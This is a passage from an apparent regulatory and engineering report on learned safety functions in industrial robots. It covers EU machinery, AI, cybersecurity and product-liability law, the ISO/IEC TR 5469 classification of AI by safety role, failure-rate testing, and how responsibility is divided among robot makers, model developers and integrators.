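The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, would have applied to learned safety functions in machines alongside the Machinery Regulation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate AI Act assessment.

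The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, logs and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to limit their liability in the meantime by basing risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology.

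DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from an industry association, welcomed the end of double assessment and put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two trade unionists, objects that the change leaves workers' protection unsettled for two years. The delay is a weak objection, since the AI Act's rules for learned safety parts in other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, and learned safety functions in machines will need a notified body well before then. A stronger objection is that the protection now depends on the Commission finishing its work on time.

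Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring that self-evolving machines be able to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the recording serves only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so the driver gains no right to see it.

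The amendment also leaves a gap in what the model developer owes the robot maker. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. That duty does not apply directly to machinery, and it is not among the provisions that the Commission has to copy. A developer could therefore owe such an agreement to a maker of surgical robots but not to a maker of factory arms using the same policy. The factory-arm maker has to negotiate one, which should at least cover known failures, notice of updates, and the right to keep using an old version.

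Another change to the Machinery Regulation is coming. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records a provisional agreement from May 2026 on digital documents and common specifications. The agreement does not shift responsibility for the learned policy.

### Security updates and reports of attacks

The Machinery Regulation covers cybersecurity only where it affects the machine's safety, as ABB's *What machine builders need to know about the EU Machinery Regulation* points out. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of connected hardware and software more broadly. It requires the robot maker to check the security of components it buys, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A model developer that sells its policy as a separate software product has these duties too, and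 so does an integrator that sells the cell as its own product.

Manufacturers have to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. For a learned policy, this means the factory could fix a vulnerability in the update service without also accepting a version that lifts heavier castings.

Reporting duties already apply, including for older robots. When the robot maker learns that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its robots, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours of learning about it.

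For almost eleven months in 2027, machines must resist corruption under the Machinery Regulation, but most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not yet apply. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to align the dates, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026 and manufacturers might have to go through compliance twice. The cost argument is reasonable for complicated products, but it does not justify delaying basic measures such as unique passwords, which need no new standard.

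### Who pays after an accident

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. A worker hit by the arm could claim against the integrator, the robot maker and, if the policy made the robot defective, the model developer. Each liable company would owe the worker the full amount, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The factory could not use the directive to recover the cost of damaged stock, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

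Updates extend the robot maker's responsibility. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from an update within its control, including one it allows another company to send. A robot maker that lets the developer send new versions straight to customers can therefore be liable for software it has never tested. It can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design, for example because the robot maker left out a speed limit that the developer had specified.

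A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. An injured person normally has three years to sue, but the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions for only one year, so a robot maker that wants to be able to prove its safety controller worked should keep those records longer.

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and federal law does not require anyone to certify an industrial robot before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no robot-specific standard and relies on general rules, including the employer's duty to remove recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary. Injured workers usually receive workers' compensation and cannot sue their employer, so they sue the suppliers under state law. The same companies may pay in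 Europe and America, but American law gives them less guidance beforehand on who must check an update.

### Sorting AI by its role in a safety function

The laws do not specify what evidence would make a learned component acceptable. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, addresses this by sorting uses of AI into levels according to their role. The examples and evidence in the table apply these levels to robots.

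| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Learned person detector that replaces the light curtain | That the detector reduces risk as reliably as the function requires |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | Model that warns a technician about brake wear | That wrong or missing warnings cannot disable the safety function |
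| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Tool that drafts the safety controller's program | That engineers have checked the tool's output |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Learned policy that chooses the arm's motions | How often the policy triggers the safety function, and that the function can cope |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Model that counts finished parts on a separate computer | That the separation works |

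The learned policy in the example belongs at level C. The robot maker should therefore compare how often the policy triggers protective stops before and after each update. Moving the policy to a separate computer does not by itself bring it to level D, because the policy still decides where the arm goes.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology, such as a small decision tree that they can check completely, using existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

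A narrow person detector could fall into class II. Its maker would need evidence about the training data, the training process and the detector's behaviour in use. Evidence about the training data could show that the images include people crouching, carrying boxes and standing in poor light. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters would probably fall into class III if it had a safety function.

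ISO and IEC have been developing a successor to the technical report, TS 22440. It is a technical specification, so it can set requirements, while a technical report can only provide information. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples, and builds on the report's idea of matching the evidence to the AI's role.

### Whether learned components should perform safety functions

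Michael Bearman's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive but argues that it should not be responsible for safety. The required failure rates support that view. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. If every mistake were dangerous, performance level d would allow at most one in about 417 million movements at that pace. Most mistakes are harmless, but to meet that limit, only about one in four million could be dangerous.

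Conventional safety devices cannot deal with some hazards. A laser scanner can detect an object beside the robot but cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, and no speed limit prevents a hazard like Barez's kettle. A robot that stops for every pallet may also annoy staff so much that they switch off its protection. European law permits learned safety functions but requires a notified body to assess them.

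Much of the disagreement is about whether tests can establish a low enough failure rate. Suppose people walk up to the robot twice an hour, and every missed detection is dangerous. To reach performance level d, the detector may miss at most one approach in two million. By the 3/λ reasoning, its maker would need about six million test approaches without a miss. A vision company could assemble that many recordings, but it would be harder to show that they are independent of one another and resemble the factory where the robot works, with its lighting, uniforms and dirty lenses.

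For now, the evidence favours using a learned detector to add stops to those from a conventional device such as a light curtain. If the detector misses somebody, the curtain still works. The drawback is more needless stops, which can themselves be dangerous on a humanoid. Replacing the curtain with the detector is much harder to justify, especially where a curtain would be adequate.

### What two suppliers take on

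Google DeepMind develops the Gemini Robotics models. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a framework of semantic, physical and operational safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but useful together. It includes an example of a task that no conventional safety controller could do, in which a model analyzes a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene.

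Google DeepMind also says its models can detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop. It describes this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot maker can therefore use it as an extra precaution, but cannot rely on it when calculating the performance level of a protective stop. The company has not tested the models on every make of robot, and leaves their safe use to the customer.

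Nvidia offers more of the equipment a safety function needs. Its Halos for Robotics, announced in June 2026, combines an industrial computer, a link for real-time sensor data and safety software (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). The software includes designs for using external cameras to extend a robot's perception and AI agents to adjust its behaviour. An accredited inspection laboratory helps customers prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, was the first to use the system.

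This could save a robot maker years of work on the computer and its operating software. But a computer prepared for certification is not yet certified, and its certificate would cover only one part of the path from sensor to motor. If an external camera or an AI agent becomes part of a safety function, the robot maker needs evidence for that part too.

With either supplier, the robot maker still has to define the safety functions, measure how quickly the robot stops, calculate the failure rate of each complete chain and find a safe state. Neither supplier's offer includes a risk assessment of a particular cell, which remains the integrator's responsibility.

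### Dividing the work

The table divides responsibility for the arm in the example. The last column follows from the European laws. The other columns describe a sensible contract, because those laws leave much of this division to the companies.

| Part of the interface | Who specifies it | Who may change it | Who tests it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion commands and their time limit | Robot maker | Robot maker, after consulting the developer | Robot maker | Robot maker for the arm, integrator for the cell |
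| Policy version | Robot maker and developer | Developer, once the robot maker and integrator approve | Developer on tasks, robot maker on the arm, integrator in the cell | Integrator for the cell's compliance; all three may owe compensation for a defect |
| Speed, force and position limits | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator, or whoever substantially modifies the cell |
| Safety controller's program | Robot maker | Robot maker | Robot maker, with a notified body where the law requires one | Robot maker for the controller, integrator for its use in the cell |
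| Learned person detector used as a safety function | Its supplier and the integrator | Its supplier, after a new assessment | Notified body, and integrator in the cell | Its supplier if sold separately, integrator for the cell |
| Records of interventions and updates | Robot maker and integrator | Nobody, once written | Integrator | Integrator for the ability to record, factory for keeping the records |

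The policy version is the only row where three companies test the same thing, and each could assume that another has checked the heavier castings. The contract should name the company that must compare the new version with the old risk assessment, and require the old version to stay in use until that company has done so.
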